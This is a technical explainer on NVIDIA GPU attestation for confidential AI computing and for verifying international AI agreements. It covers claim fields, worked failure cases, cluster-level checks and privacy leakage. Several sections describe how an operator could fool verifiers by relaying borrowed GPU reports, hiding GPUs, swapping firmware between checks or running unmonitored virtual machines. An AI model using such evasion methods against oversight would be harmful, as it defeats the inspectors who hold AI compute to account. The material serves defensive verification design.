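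An NRAS result follows an internet standard for attestation results and has an overall token plus one token for each device. The overall token contains a hash of each device's findings, so nobody can swap in another device's findings unnoticed. NVIDIA runs NRAS in an attested enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that can prove what software it is running. The enclave protects the checks from tampering by others, but the relying party still relies on NVIDIA's assessment of its own chip.

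NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* calls this route the most secure on grounds of convenience and upkeep, since NVIDIA manages the certificates and updates the policies. The route is reasonable for a hospital that already trusts NVIDIA and might set up its own verifier badly. An inspector has more reason to run a separate verifier. The reference values would still come from NVIDIA, but the inspector could keep the evidence and the RIM files, repeat the check later, and notice if NVIDIA had changed the values for an old version.

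Users of an attestation service should compare its verdict with the evidence they sent. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) makes this point about Intel's attestation service, in which the evaluators found a bug they described as non-malicious. A user who skips the comparison is trusting the service instead of the hardware. With NRAS, the user should at least check the token's signature and nonce.

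NVIDIA's *Integration Options* is inconsistent about whether a local verifier can work offline. It says there are no network dependencies after the initial setup, but its comparison table rates the dependency as medium. In practice, the verifier needs either a connection or stored data. Stored certificate statuses go out of date, so a disconnected site can't learn that NVIDIA revoked a certificate after the statuses were stored.

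Checking online has its own drawbacks. NVIDIA announced that from August 2025 it would slow down requests made without an API key to its attestation services. Intel warns that if NRAS responds slowly, the nonce may expire before the check is complete. Online checks also reveal to NVIDIA which GPU someone is checking.

### Four GPUs, four results

Suppose the hospital's rented server has four H100s, all with driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01. The hospital sends a nonce and receives the results below. The values are invented, but the field names are NVIDIA's. NVIDIA calls each field a "claim".

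| Claim | GPU-0: sound | GPU-1: mismatch | GPU-2: debugging on | GPU-3: certificate on hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | true | true | true |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | true | true | true | true |
| `secboot` | true | true | true | true |
| `measres` | success | **fail** | fail | success |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | disabled | **enabled** | disabled |
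| `x-nvidia-cert-status` for the GPU's chain | valid | valid | valid | **revoked** |
| `x-nvidia-cert-revocation-reason` | null | null | null | **CERT_HOLD** |

The overall result, `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, is false because not every GPU passed. If the hospital's virtual machine uses only GPU-0, the hospital can request a new result for that GPU alone and then release its decryption key. Otherwise it should withhold the key until someone has dealt with the other three.

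The `measres` claim shows that at least one of GPU-1's records differs from the reference values. The cause may be harmless. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the fuses and therefore the measurements. Drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the repaired state as legitimate, and 550.90.07 is on NVIDIA's list of affected versions. The operator should install a newer driver, and the hospital should repeat the check with a new nonce. The hospital shouldn't accept memory repair as an explanation without that check, because a dishonest operator could give the same explanation.

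If the mismatch persists with supported versions in production mode, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes. The current claims don't identify the record that failed. An older version of the format listed the record's number and its measured and expected values, and a verifier that makes its own comparison can still recover these details.

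GPU-2's `dbgstat` claim shows that debugging is enabled. Debugging tools can expose what a GPU is doing, so the hospital should not send it patient data. The `measres` check also fails here because developer-tools mode can cause measurement mismatches, according to NVIDIA. The operator should restart the GPU in production mode, and the hospital should then request a new report. The hospital's policy should test `dbgstat` directly rather than rely on a measurement mismatch to detect debugging.

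GPU-3's measurements are fine, but NVIDIA has put a certificate in its chain on hold. Under the general standard for certificates, the issuer can later lift a hold, unlike an ordinary revocation. NVIDIA's result includes a warning in `x-nvidia-attestation-warning`. By default, nvattest stops when it finds a hold, though the user can tell it to continue. The hospital should leave that option off, ask NVIDIA for the reason and check again later. If NVIDIA makes the revocation permanent, the hospital will need to replace the GPU.

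NVIDIA can also put a RIM file's certificate on hold, which affects every GPU with the driver or VBIOS version that the file covers. The remedy is to change versions, and the GPU may be fine. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the RIM status for each supported combination.

When NRAS can't complete a check, it returns an error code and an empty claim. The code shows whether, for example, a RIM file was missing or the connection to the OCSP service failed. An operator who controls the network can deliberately break that connection, so a relying party such as the hospital should treat a missing result as a failure and withhold the key.

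### What a match means

NVIDIA describes attestation as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and is running authentic NVIDIA firmware. "Authentic" means the firmware came from NVIDIA. If every record matches, NVIDIA has approved the GPU's measured firmware and settings for the reported versions.

It is easy to misunderstand which software this check covers. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described compiling and loading a modified kernel module, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside the operating system, on the CPU. The developer had assumed that the driver's reference values were hashes of such modules, and was surprised when the GPU still passed.

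According to the answer on the forum, NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. The GPU measures the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loaded. So the "driver" measurements cover GPU firmware that NVIDIA distributes with a driver version, and the kernel module can change without affecting them.

This matters because the kernel module holds the keys to the encrypted session with the GPU, and a malicious module could leak them while the GPU kept producing valid reports. To rule this out, the relying party has to verify the virtual machine's software through the CPU's attestation. The developer suggested two Linux features that could help: IMA, which records hashes of files as the system uses them, and dm-verity, which checks a disk's contents against a known hash.

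The developer also asked whether anyone could reproduce the driver measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply didn't address this. For open-source software, an outsider can often reproduce a measurement by compiling the published source under fixed conditions and hashing the result. If the hash matches the measurement, the outsider knows which source code the machine's software was built from and can read it.

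NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed, so an outsider can't do the same. NVIDIA supplies both the firmware and the reference values, and a match shows that the two agree. If NVIDIA had built a hidden function into a release, by choice or under government pressure, that release would still match its reference values.

A match shows that the operator hasn't replaced the measured firmware, which is most of what the hospital wants to know. An inspector learns this too, but may suspect that NVIDIA has approved a special build for one cluster. Comparing RIM files obtained in several countries would make such a build harder to conceal, although it wouldn't reveal a function hidden in the version that everyone uses.

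### How far CENSUS could reproduce the measurements

CENSUS, a security company, tested how much of a real system an outsider can rebuild. It had early access to Google Cloud machines with H100s and Intel processors that support TDX, Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines. It tried to reproduce measurements only on the CPU side, where more of the software is open.

| Component | What CENSUS found |
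|---|---|
| Operating-system image, which CENSUS assembled from Ubuntu 24.04 | It could calculate the main measurement in advance, and the value matched exactly |
| Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs the processor's reports | It rebuilt the program from Intel's source and got the same hash |
| Google's firmware for starting the virtual machine | It could reproduce the measurement with a Google tool, but Google did not provide the source code |
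| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the virtual machines | It found no official way to rebuild the module, and had to treat the measurement as a black box |
| H100 firmware | It sent the GPU's report to NRAS for comparison with NVIDIA's values |

Users can reproduce the measurement of Google's firmware without knowing what the code does. CENSUS concluded that without the source, users must either accept the firmware blindly or put considerable work into reverse engineering it. The rebuilds from source also needed care, because one build script reused any old build environment it found on the computer, which could change the output and make a genuine program appear not to match.

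GPU attestation worked as expected. CENSUS reached the same conclusion as the forum thread about the kernel driver, and noted that the report doesn't show whether the GPU is in its ready state.

CENSUS's client verified the virtual machine first, then asked it over an encrypted connection to attest the GPU. The CPU's report contained a hash of the certificate for that connection, so the client knew it was still talking to the same virtual machine. The virtual machine generated the nonce for the GPU, so the client relied on it to ensure that the GPU's report was fresh. This is acceptable only if the client has properly checked the software in the virtual machine.

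CENSUS could verify Intel's quoting enclave thoroughly because Intel publishes the enclave's source code and instructions for building an identical copy. An inspector would need the same from NVIDIA to verify an H100 this way, along with an explanation of what each of the 64 records measures.

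## From one device to a whole cluster

Suppose an operator sends an inspector reports from 1,000 GPUs, and every signature, nonce and measurement is correct. The inspector can compare the identifiers in the reports to make sure that each came from a different GPU. So the operator has access to 1,000 genuine GPUs with approved firmware, but they could be spread across three buildings. The reports don't cover the CPUs and network cards around the GPUs, or any GPUs that the operator left out. They also don't show which firmware the GPUs were running an hour earlier.

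According to Gloria Z, a declaration about a data center must be accurate, follow the agreed policy and be complete. GPU reports are poor evidence of completeness because each describes only one device.

### Joining the reports from one server

Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone isn't a complete confidential computing solution. The CPU signs a report about the virtual machine, and each GPU signs its own. Putting these reports in one file doesn't show that they came from the same machine. Intel's software collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately, and its documentation allows the GPU's server to be local or remote. An attacker could therefore use the relay attack that threatens a single GPU here too, presenting a sound CPU's report alongside reports from GPUs in another rack.

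The software inside the virtual machine can prevent this. In outline, the procedure is:

1. The virtual machine starts, and the CPU measures its software.
2. The verifier sends a nonce. The software opens an encrypted session with each GPU and requests a report that includes the nonce.
3. The software computes a hash *D* over the nonce, the virtual machine's public key *K* and the evidence *E* from each of, say, eight GPUs: *D* = H( nonce ‖ *K* ‖ *E*₁ ‖ … ‖ *E*₈ )
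4. The CPU signs a report that contains both *D* and the measurement of the software.
5. The verifier checks the CPU's report, recomputes *D* from the GPU evidence it received, and then checks each GPU.

If the operator swaps in another GPU's evidence after step 4, the verifier's value of *D* won't match the signed one. If the operator changes the software to accept a distant GPU's report in step 2, the CPU's measurement will change. As in CENSUS's test, the verifier must know what the approved software does.

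Real designs vary in the details. Gloria Z describes one from the company Tinfoil, in which a small program runs first in the virtual machine, fetches the GPUs' attestations and adds the outcomes to the report that the CPU signs. *Composite Attestation* (Gururaj, 2026) describes a similar link for a commercial Fortanix product.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate service that checks the CPU's and GPU's reports before it releases any keys. A module in the virtual machine's operating system requests the GPU's report at start-up and sends it to the service with the CPU's. If both are acceptable, the service issues a signing key. The module then hashes the AI program and signs the hash, and the service sends the decryption keys only if that hash is also on the user's approved list. The benchmarks used a server with one H200, so they don't show how well the scheme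 works across several GPUs.

A combined result can also hide a problem with one part. In Intel's sample, `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, which covers only the GPUs, is true, but the CPU's status is "OutOfDate" and six security advisories apply to it. The hospital from the earlier examples would need a policy that tests the CPU's status as well.

Switches and network cards need their own checks. In rack-scale systems, NVIDIA puts the NVLink switches in separate units called switch trays, and its *Switch System Attestation View* covers the tray for GB200 systems. Five external roots of trust sign measurements for the BMC, a reprogrammable chip, the CPU's firmware and the two switches. A TPM covers the bootloaders and some firmware settings. The BMC collects the five signed reports, and the verifier communicates only with the BMC.

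The BMC can't alter a signed report without detection, but a compromised one could omit a report or fetch one from a different tray. A verifier should therefore know in advance how many components to expect and which keys they have. It should also supply its own nonce, because one of the tray's interfaces lets the BMC choose one if the verifier doesn't. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, the two switches share a set of reference values because they normally run the same firmware, though they can differ briefly during an update.

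NVIDIA's documentation now explains the five network card entries that the IETF wiki page left mostly unexplained. For the ConnectX-7, NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* identifies the four-byte value as the version of the measurement format, and the four hashes as those of the card's firmware at four successive boot levels. NVIDIA also supports attestation on the ConnectX-8.

However, neither NVIDIA's GPU and switch claims nor Intel's combined result includes these cards. A verifier has to query them separately and find its own way to tie them to a server. The hospital can largely avoid the problem by encrypting data before it leaves the virtual machine. An inspector has more reason to care, because the cards connect servers into a cluster.

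### Checking the wiring between GPUs and switches

Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims has three optional fields that describe NVLink connections, one in the list for GPUs and two in the *nvSwitch Claims*. "PDI" stands for physical data interface.

| Claim | Device it describes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` | GPU | Identifiers for its connections to switches |
| `x-nvidia-switch-pdi` | Switch | The switch's own identifier |
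| `x-nvidia-switch-gpu-pdis` | Switch | Identifiers for its connections to GPUs |

In a Hopper server with eight GPUs and four switches, every GPU connects to every switch. Each GPU should therefore report the identifiers of exactly those four switches, and all four switches should report the same eight GPUs.

Suppose the hospital rents such a server. GPU-7 has a firmware problem, so the operator substitutes a report from a sound GPU in the server next door. The operator passes on the hospital's nonce, and the borrowed report has a valid signature and the right measurements. With invented identifiers, the hospital would see this:

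| Source of the report | Switch identifiers | Matches switches 101–104? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-0 to GPU-6 | 101, 102, 103, 104 | Yes |
| "GPU-7" | 201, 202, 203, 204 | No |

The operator could instead leave GPU-7 out and declare a server with seven GPUs. If GPU-7 is still connected, the switches will report eight connections, but the hospital will have only seven GPU reports. This mismatch can reveal an undeclared GPU within one server.

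A verifier can count the GPUs on a switch but may not be able to match each one to a particular report. NVIDIA's GPU claims have no field for the GPU's own PDI, and NVIDIA doesn't document whether the identifiers from the switches correspond to the `ueid` that identifies each GPU.

NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier*, a tool for these eight-GPU servers, checks the topology itself. It attests all the GPUs, then all the switches, and then confirms that the devices are connected as expected. It sets the GPUs to their ready state only after these steps. By default, the tool requests version 2.0 of the claims, which doesn't include the wiring fields, so anyone who wants to repeat the check independently should request version 3.0. Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs doesn't include the fields either.

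A complete server in another city would also pass the wiring check. To address this, an inspector could visit the site and record the switches' identity keys. Later reports from GPUs connected to those switches would come from the same server, though the inspector would still need some assurance that nobody had moved it.

The identifiers also don't extend beyond the NVLink network, which on these Hopper systems means a single server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers an operator who mixes compliant and non-compliant chips in one cluster and uses the non-compliant ones to exchange data without a record. It suggests that each chip could require a verifier-signed certificate from the other chips before working with them. Alternatively, a CPU could keep a list of the cluster's members and include it in the signed record. Encryption or occasional challenges could then confirm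 that the same chips stay connected. These are proposals for new system software, and NVIDIA's current claims contain no such list.

### What Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin support

Older papers on AI governance sometimes describe confidential computing as limited to one GPU. This is out of date.

| Generation | Documented scale | Traffic between GPUs | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight GPUs and four switches in one server | Unencrypted over NVLink in multi-GPU mode | GPUs, switches and the wiring between them |
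| Blackwell | Eight GPUs in one server | Encrypted over NVLink | Up to eight GPUs per request, along with the CPU |
| Vera Rubin | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Encrypted over NVLink | Announced for the whole rack, with few public details |

NVIDIA supports two arrangements on Hopper. In the first, an operator puts all the GPUs in ordinary confidential computing mode and assigns each one to a virtual machine. NVIDIA treats the NVLink connections and switches as untrusted in this mode, so a GPU must encrypt data before sending it over them. In the second, called "protected PCIe" mode (PCIe is the connection between CPU and GPU), all eight GPUs belong to one virtual machine. They exchange data unencrypted to save time, which means the user has to trust the switches, so the tool attests the switches as well as the GPUs. The tool wouldn't detect someone physically tapping the connections.

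Blackwell encrypts the NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran AI models on a server with eight B200s, with and without confidential computing. With well-configured software, confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1–3% during text generation. For training on all eight GPUs, the reduction was 10–13%, which they attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. They assumed the system was secure and didn't measure attestation, so their results show that multi-GPU confidential computing is practical, but not that it is secure.

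Gloria Z lists the size of frontier models as a challenge, saying they are too large for a single trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area). Whether they fit depends on where the environment's boundary is drawn. Eight B200s with 183 GB of usable memory each have 1,464 GB in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB, so it would fit and leave some memory for computation. The objection still holds for training runs that use thousands of GPUs. At Intel's limit of eight GPUs per request, a cluster of 10,000 would need 1,250 requests, and someone would have to combine the results. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers but expect it to be harder to protect efficiently.

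Vera Rubin should extend the boundary to a rack. NVIDIA says its NVL72 system has confidential computing across the full rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between the GPUs and CPUs, including all NVLink traffic. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* adds that the system provides hardware attestation and that Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and other cloud providers are adopting it.

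It is less clear what a verifier will receive. Intel's service lists support for only Hopper and Blackwell, and its per-request limit would split a 72-GPU rack into nine requests. A rack-scale result would be most useful if it included the wiring, so a verifier could confirm that all 72 GPUs belonged to the same rack.

### Devices that the operator never declared

A verifier can query every declared GPU remotely. Opening servers to look for tampering takes much longer, so an inspector would probably open only a random sample of them.

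Suppose 100 of 10,000 declared GPUs are non-compliant, and the inspector chooses 300 at random. The first choice misses the non-compliant GPUs with probability 9,900/10,000. If it does, the second misses them with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on. The probability that all 300 miss is

(9,900/10,000) × (9,899/9,999) × … × (9,601/9,701) ≈ 0.047

The inspector finds at least one non-compliant GPU about 95% of the time, as long as the inspection can recognise the problem and the operator can't swap GPUs after learning which ones the inspector chose. If only 10 GPUs are non-compliant, the chance falls to about 26%.

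An inspector who samples GPUs from the operator's list cannot find an undeclared one, even by checking all 10,000 on the list.

A small omission can matter. Gloria Z considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, where 1% of the capacity goes unaccounted for. Over 100 days, that 1% amounts to

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds per day × 100 days ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

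It reaches 10²⁴ after about 116 days. Gloria Z uses 10²⁴ because it is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The estimate assumes the GPUs run at full speed without interruption. At 40% of full speed, they would need about 290 days.

The missing 1% might be 100 hidden GPUs, or about 14 minutes a day on every declared GPU with no hidden hardware.

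To detect hidden hardware, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, with possible exemptions for people who own only a few. Inspectors would confirm the chips' locations and owners, perhaps with help from cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. A GPU's identity key could be one such identifier if nobody could copy it. Chips already sold would be harder to trace. The paper cites an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Losing track of 1% of them would leave 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs unaccounted for, more than the example cluster contains.

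To detect hidden use of declared GPUs, the paper proposes compute accounting. Each signed record of a job would state how many GPU-hours it used, and the verifier would compare the sum with the total available. Over 30 days, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours, so a 1% gap would be 72,000 GPU-hours, which repairs and idle time could easily explain. Power meters and other external sensors provide a separate estimate of how heavily the GPUs were used, but according to the paper they are suitable mainly where a small undeclared fraction isn't a major concern. Whistleblowers and staff interviews might therefore be more useful than better meters for finding an omission this small.

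### Firmware changed between checks

A GPU could pass a check, restart with different firmware, and return to the approved version before the next check. Secure boot on an H100 should limit the operator to firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but the operator might still load an old version with a known flaw or switch on debugging. Nonces and signatures would not reveal this afterwards.

The hospital has some protection while it uses the GPU, because a restart should destroy the keys for the encrypted session. The hospital's software would then lose its connection and could demand a new report. An inspector who isn't running anything on the GPU has no such session. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several remedies.

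Much hardware has an option to disable secure boot, and a firmware update could remove that option. The chip would then run only approved firmware between checks as well as during them. Hardware vendors have tried this before, but their implementations had flaws that attackers could exploit. It may also be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the vendor to the verifier.

A secure counter in the chip's hardware would increase by one for every clock cycle in which the chip ran without properly signed firmware, and nothing could reduce the count. The verifier would read the counter at each check, and any increase since the previous check would reveal a violation. The counter has to be large enough not to return to an earlier value. At two billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would start again from zero after about two seconds, but a 64-bit counter would last for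 more than 290 years.

**Randomly timed queries.** The verifier would ask for a report at an unpredictable moment and allow less time for the answer than the operator would need to restore the approved firmware. If the altered firmware runs for a fraction *f* of the time, then *k* independent queries catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If firmware runs 1% of the time, 300 queries have a 95% chance of detecting it. The queries must be at different times, because if the operator switches the whole cluster over at once, querying 300 GPUs in the same second is no better than querying one. According to the paper, this method also may not work if the operator keeps the cluster disconnected from outside networks for security. A device inside the building could send the queries instead, but both sides would then have to trust that device.

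To check that a machine has run continuously, a verifier could use an electricity meter, which might show when the machine stopped. Alternatively, the verifier could send the chip an encrypted password when it starts, and approved firmware would keep the password only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If the firmware can later return the password, the chip has probably been running since it received it. This works only if the firmware never reveals the password to anyone else and the operator can't read the memory.

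The paper also describes offline licensing, in which a chip would lose some of its functions unless it regularly received confirmation from the verifier. This would give the verifier power over the operator's hardware, which a rival state might not accept.

NVIDIA's current GPU claims have no field for the number of restarts or the time since the last one, and a secure counter would require new hardware. Random queries and external sensors are therefore the most practical options for existing H100s.

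### A sound start followed by a different running state

Approved software can start correctly and then change while running without affecting the start-up measurements. In Gloria Z's example, an attacker takes control of the virtual machine's operating system after start-up and then replaces programs, shared code or configuration files. A similar attack on a GPU's running firmware could leave its start-up measurements unchanged.

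The start-up measurements may also be incomplete. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits emphasised this problem when it audited WhatsApp's system for private AI processing. The measurements need to include settings that affect a program's behaviour, such as feature switches and launch options, because otherwise an operator could run approved code in an unapproved way.

Tinfoil's design deals with part of this problem. The measured start-up options commit the virtual machine to a particular configuration file, and the first program to run enforces the file's requirements. Another precaution is to leave out anything that could change the system later, such as tools for installing software or logging in remotely. This gives an attacker fewer ways in, but a flaw in the remaining software could still provide one.

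Schambach and colleagues address the risk that a legitimate administrator could read sensitive data on a machine that has passed attestation. Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, which lets an administrator open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. The researchers' system measures the AI program separately, gives the decryption keys only to that program, and disables the operating system's functions for copying the contents of memory. This protects the program's secrets from the administrator, but the system wouldn't necessarily detect an attacker who took over the program after it had received the keys.

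An attested virtual machine also provides no evidence about other virtual machines on the same server. Gloria Z considers this a major gap, because the operator could run a monitored virtual machine for the inspector and an unmonitored one beside it. Hopper's protected PCIe mode should make this harder, because it assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine and a second would have only the CPU. But when the first virtual machine shuts down, the operator can assign the GPUs to another, and the inspector won't know until the next check.

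## What the report reveals, and to whom

Frequent checks of a cluster produce many reports over time about the operator's machines. Supporters of attestation argue that disclosing these reports does the operator little harm, because they contain hashes and identifiers but no model weights, prompts or training data.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* comes close to this claim. It suggests that a company running its AI model on a customer's private data agree with the customer on measured builds and attestation evidence, so that neither needs unrestricted review of the other's source code. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies that the attestation logs sent to the security-monitoring system hold no payload data, presumably users' inputs and outputs. In the AI-governance literature, Ansari writes that a developer could prove facts about a workload (the programs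 and data that a GPU runs) to a regulator without revealing the model's architecture, training data or weights. This goes further than NVIDIA's claim, but Ansari says the technique still needs research before it is good enough for governance.

The claim seems to be accurate for the GPU report itself. The introduction to NVIDIA's RIM service lists what the GPU measures: its hardware configuration, the VBIOS, the state of the hardware after initialization, runtime settings, the driver's microcode and some signed proprietary data. None of these is a model or a dataset. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so an outsider can't confirm that each record holds only what NVIDIA describes. A record that matches its published reference value can't carry a hidden message, because anyone could have predicted its content, but a record without a reference value could carry one. A suspicious host government would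 probably check those records first.

The claim also covers only the report. NVIDIA warns that attestation doesn't protect against an application that logs its own users' data, so prompts could leak from a machine that passes every check. The operator can also learn a little by watching the hardware. Gu and colleagues found that in confidential computing mode, the H100's driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable. They also got some indication of the size of large memory transfers from how long the transfers took.

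### The fields one by one

The table uses the field names from NVIDIA's list of GPU claims. The last column gives possible inferences, some of which need outside information such as sales records.

| Field | What it shows directly | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | The GPU model | Rough performance and age, and which export rules apply |
| `ueid` | Which individual GPU this is | Fleet size and the GPU's movements; with sales records, who bought it and when |
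| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | The driver version | Known flaws that the operator hasn't patched, and how quickly it installs updates |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | The version of the board's firmware | Unpatched flaws, and perhaps which GPUs the operator bought or serviced together |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on | If it is off, a possible way to load altered firmware |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debugging is on | If it is on, probably a development machine, and one that is easier to spy on |
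| `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` (optional) | Identifiers for the GPU's connections to switches | Which GPUs share a server, and so part of the cluster's layout |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values | A repair, a fault or unapproved firmware |
| `x-nvidia-mismatch-measurement-records` (version 1.0 only) | Which records differ, with the measured and expected values | The kind of repair or change, and a mark by which to recognise the GPU |

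The most revealing field is `ueid`, short for Universal Entity ID. RFC 9711, the IETF standard that defines it, requires the identifier to be permanent, so it works like a serial number. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's claims had a second identifier for each GPU, `x-nvidia-gpu-uuid`, which later versions omit.

A customer can use these identifiers to estimate a cloud company's fleet. Suppose a competitor rents 200 GPUs, records every `ueid` and returns them. A month later it rents 200 again and recognises 10. If the cloud company assigns GPUs at random, about 10/200 of its fleet was in the first sample, which gives

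fleet size ≈ 200 × 200 / 10 = 4,000

A customer who rents GPUs repeatedly could estimate how many a cloud company has by recording how often the same device identities reappear in the reports. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many they catch again. Cloud companies don't assign GPUs entirely at random, so the estimate might cover only one data center, but that could still interest a competitor or a foreign government.

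Removing `ueid` would not always prevent recognition. Suppose that in this fleet of 4,000, one GPU in 10 has a certain driver version, one in 20 has a certain VBIOS, and one in 100 has a certain mismatch caused by a memory repair. If these features are independent, the expected number of GPUs with all three is

4,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.2

A GPU with all three is therefore probably unique. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, calls such a combination a fingerprint and warns that designers easily overlook it. It also points to less obvious identifiers, such as the serial numbers and public keys in certificates. A GPU's raw evidence includes its device identity certificate, so anyone who receives the evidence can recognise the GPU, whatever the verifier later leaves out of the result.

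RFC 9711 also defines optional fields for location, time since the last start and number of starts, none of which are in NVIDIA's list. A count of starts would help an inspector notice restarts between checks, but Ounsworth and colleagues note that an increase in the count can also confirm to an attacker that an attack worked.

### Following a GPU from one customer to the next

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples and a bank each keep their attestation results. The identifiers here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

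| | Hospital, 3 March | Bank, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Rents from | Cloud company A | Cloud company B |
| `ueid` values | 41, 42, 43, 44 | 43, 44, 87, 88 |

Each list on its own reveals little about anyone's business. If the hospital and the bank compare lists, they learn that GPUs 43 and 44 moved from one customer to the other between March and June. One may have sold or leased the hardware to the other, or both may rent from the same owner. If all of the hospital's old GPUs appeared elsewhere, an outsider might guess that the hospital had cut its AI budget or moved to newer chips.

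A firmware update between the two dates wouldn't prevent the comparison, because it doesn't change `ueid` or the device identity certificate. Replacing each `ueid` with its plain hash wouldn't prevent it either, because both customers would get the same hash for the same GPU.

An export-control authority has a reason to want attestation, because it could notice that a GPU once registered to an approved buyer had appeared somewhere else. A cloud company might accept that disclosure to the authority but object to customers and competitors learning the same thing.

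### The verifier, the relying party and the eavesdropper

Birkholz and colleagues warn in the privacy section of RFC 9334 that evidence and results can reveal a great deal about a device and possibly its users. They also recommend considering the confidentiality of reference values and policies, because an attacker can learn from them how a system defends itself.

They also point out that an attacker can sometimes infer a report's contents from what happens next. Suppose the hospital publishes a policy requiring driver 550.90.07 or later. Anyone who sees its key server release a key to a machine then knows, without reading the report, that the machine meets the requirement.

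RFC 9334 calls for integrity protection for sensitive messages but makes encrypting them optional, as long as the connection provides any secrecy they need. It makes attesters responsible for sending evidence only to verifiers they trust. An attester can first ask the verifier to attest itself, and judge the answer before sending any evidence.

RFC 9334 assumes that the attester wants to prove its trustworthiness, and mentions only in passing that a verifier or relying party might use attestation to extract information. Ounsworth and colleagues call this "coercive" use and think the RFC treats it too briefly. A treaty inspector could do this by demanding exact firmware versions and identifiers that the agreed check doesn't need. The host would find it hard to refuse because, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of violation,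 as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

Their draft separates three recipients, who need different precautions.

Some disclosure is unavoidable because the verifier has to see enough to make the comparison. Encryption in transit doesn't limit what the verifier learns, but an operator can choose which verifiers to trust and restrict what they may ask for.

The relying party usually needs only the verifier's conclusion, and in the passport model it doesn't receive the evidence. In the background-check model, the hospital's key server forwards the evidence to the verifier and can keep a readable copy unless the evidence is encrypted for the verifier alone. Even then, a detailed result could give the hospital the same identifiers and version numbers.

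TLS, the encryption that websites use, keeps most eavesdroppers from reading a report as it crosses the network. But cloud systems often end TLS at the edge of their network, so the report may then pass through internal logs and queues unencrypted. Encrypting the report itself protects it there too.

### What NVIDIA can see during a check

NVIDIA may be a recipient even when it isn't the verifier, because the usual checks call its online services.

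| Service | What the request contains | What NVIDIA can learn |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS, which makes the whole comparison | The GPU's signed report, certificates and nonce | Which GPU it is, its versions and settings, and whether it passed |
| OCSP, which gives a certificate's status | The certificate's serial number and two hashes that identify its issuer | Which GPU someone is checking, but not its settings |
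| RIM, which supplies reference values | The name of the file | The chip type and the firmware version, but not which GPU |

The OCSP request identifies the GPU because the verifier checks the status of each certificate in the chain, including the device identity certificate unique to that GPU. The serial number in NVIDIA's example request would mean little to most people, but NVIDIA signs the GPUs' identity certificates, so it can presumably match each serial number to a chip.

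An example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that the web address of a RIM request contains the driver version. Other file names listed on the IETF wiki identify VBIOS versions, switch firmware and the exact part number of a network card. A company that requests files for a new card may therefore reveal that it has bought that card.

The requests also come with a time and an IP address, and often with an API key tied to an NVIDIA account. A local verifier normally makes its OCSP and RIM requests within moments of each other, so NVIDIA could combine them to work out which GPU is running which firmware, and for which account. It wouldn't see the measurements or whether the GPU passed.

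If an operator restarted 1,000 GPUs and checked them all again, the requests could show NVIDIA the size of the cluster, the time of the restart and the new driver version. An outsider watching the operator's internet connection could infer from the encrypted traffic to NVIDIA that a round of checks was under way.

With Intel's combined service, Intel also receives the GPU's evidence before NRAS does. NVIDIA may then see Intel's IP address instead of the customer's, but the certificates still identify the GPU.

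According to the privacy notice for NVIDIA's NRAS, the company collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity and certificates to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. NVIDIA promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them for these purposes, but gives no fixed period. The RIM service has the same notice, although the documented RIM request contains no device identity. NVIDIA may be using one text for several services.

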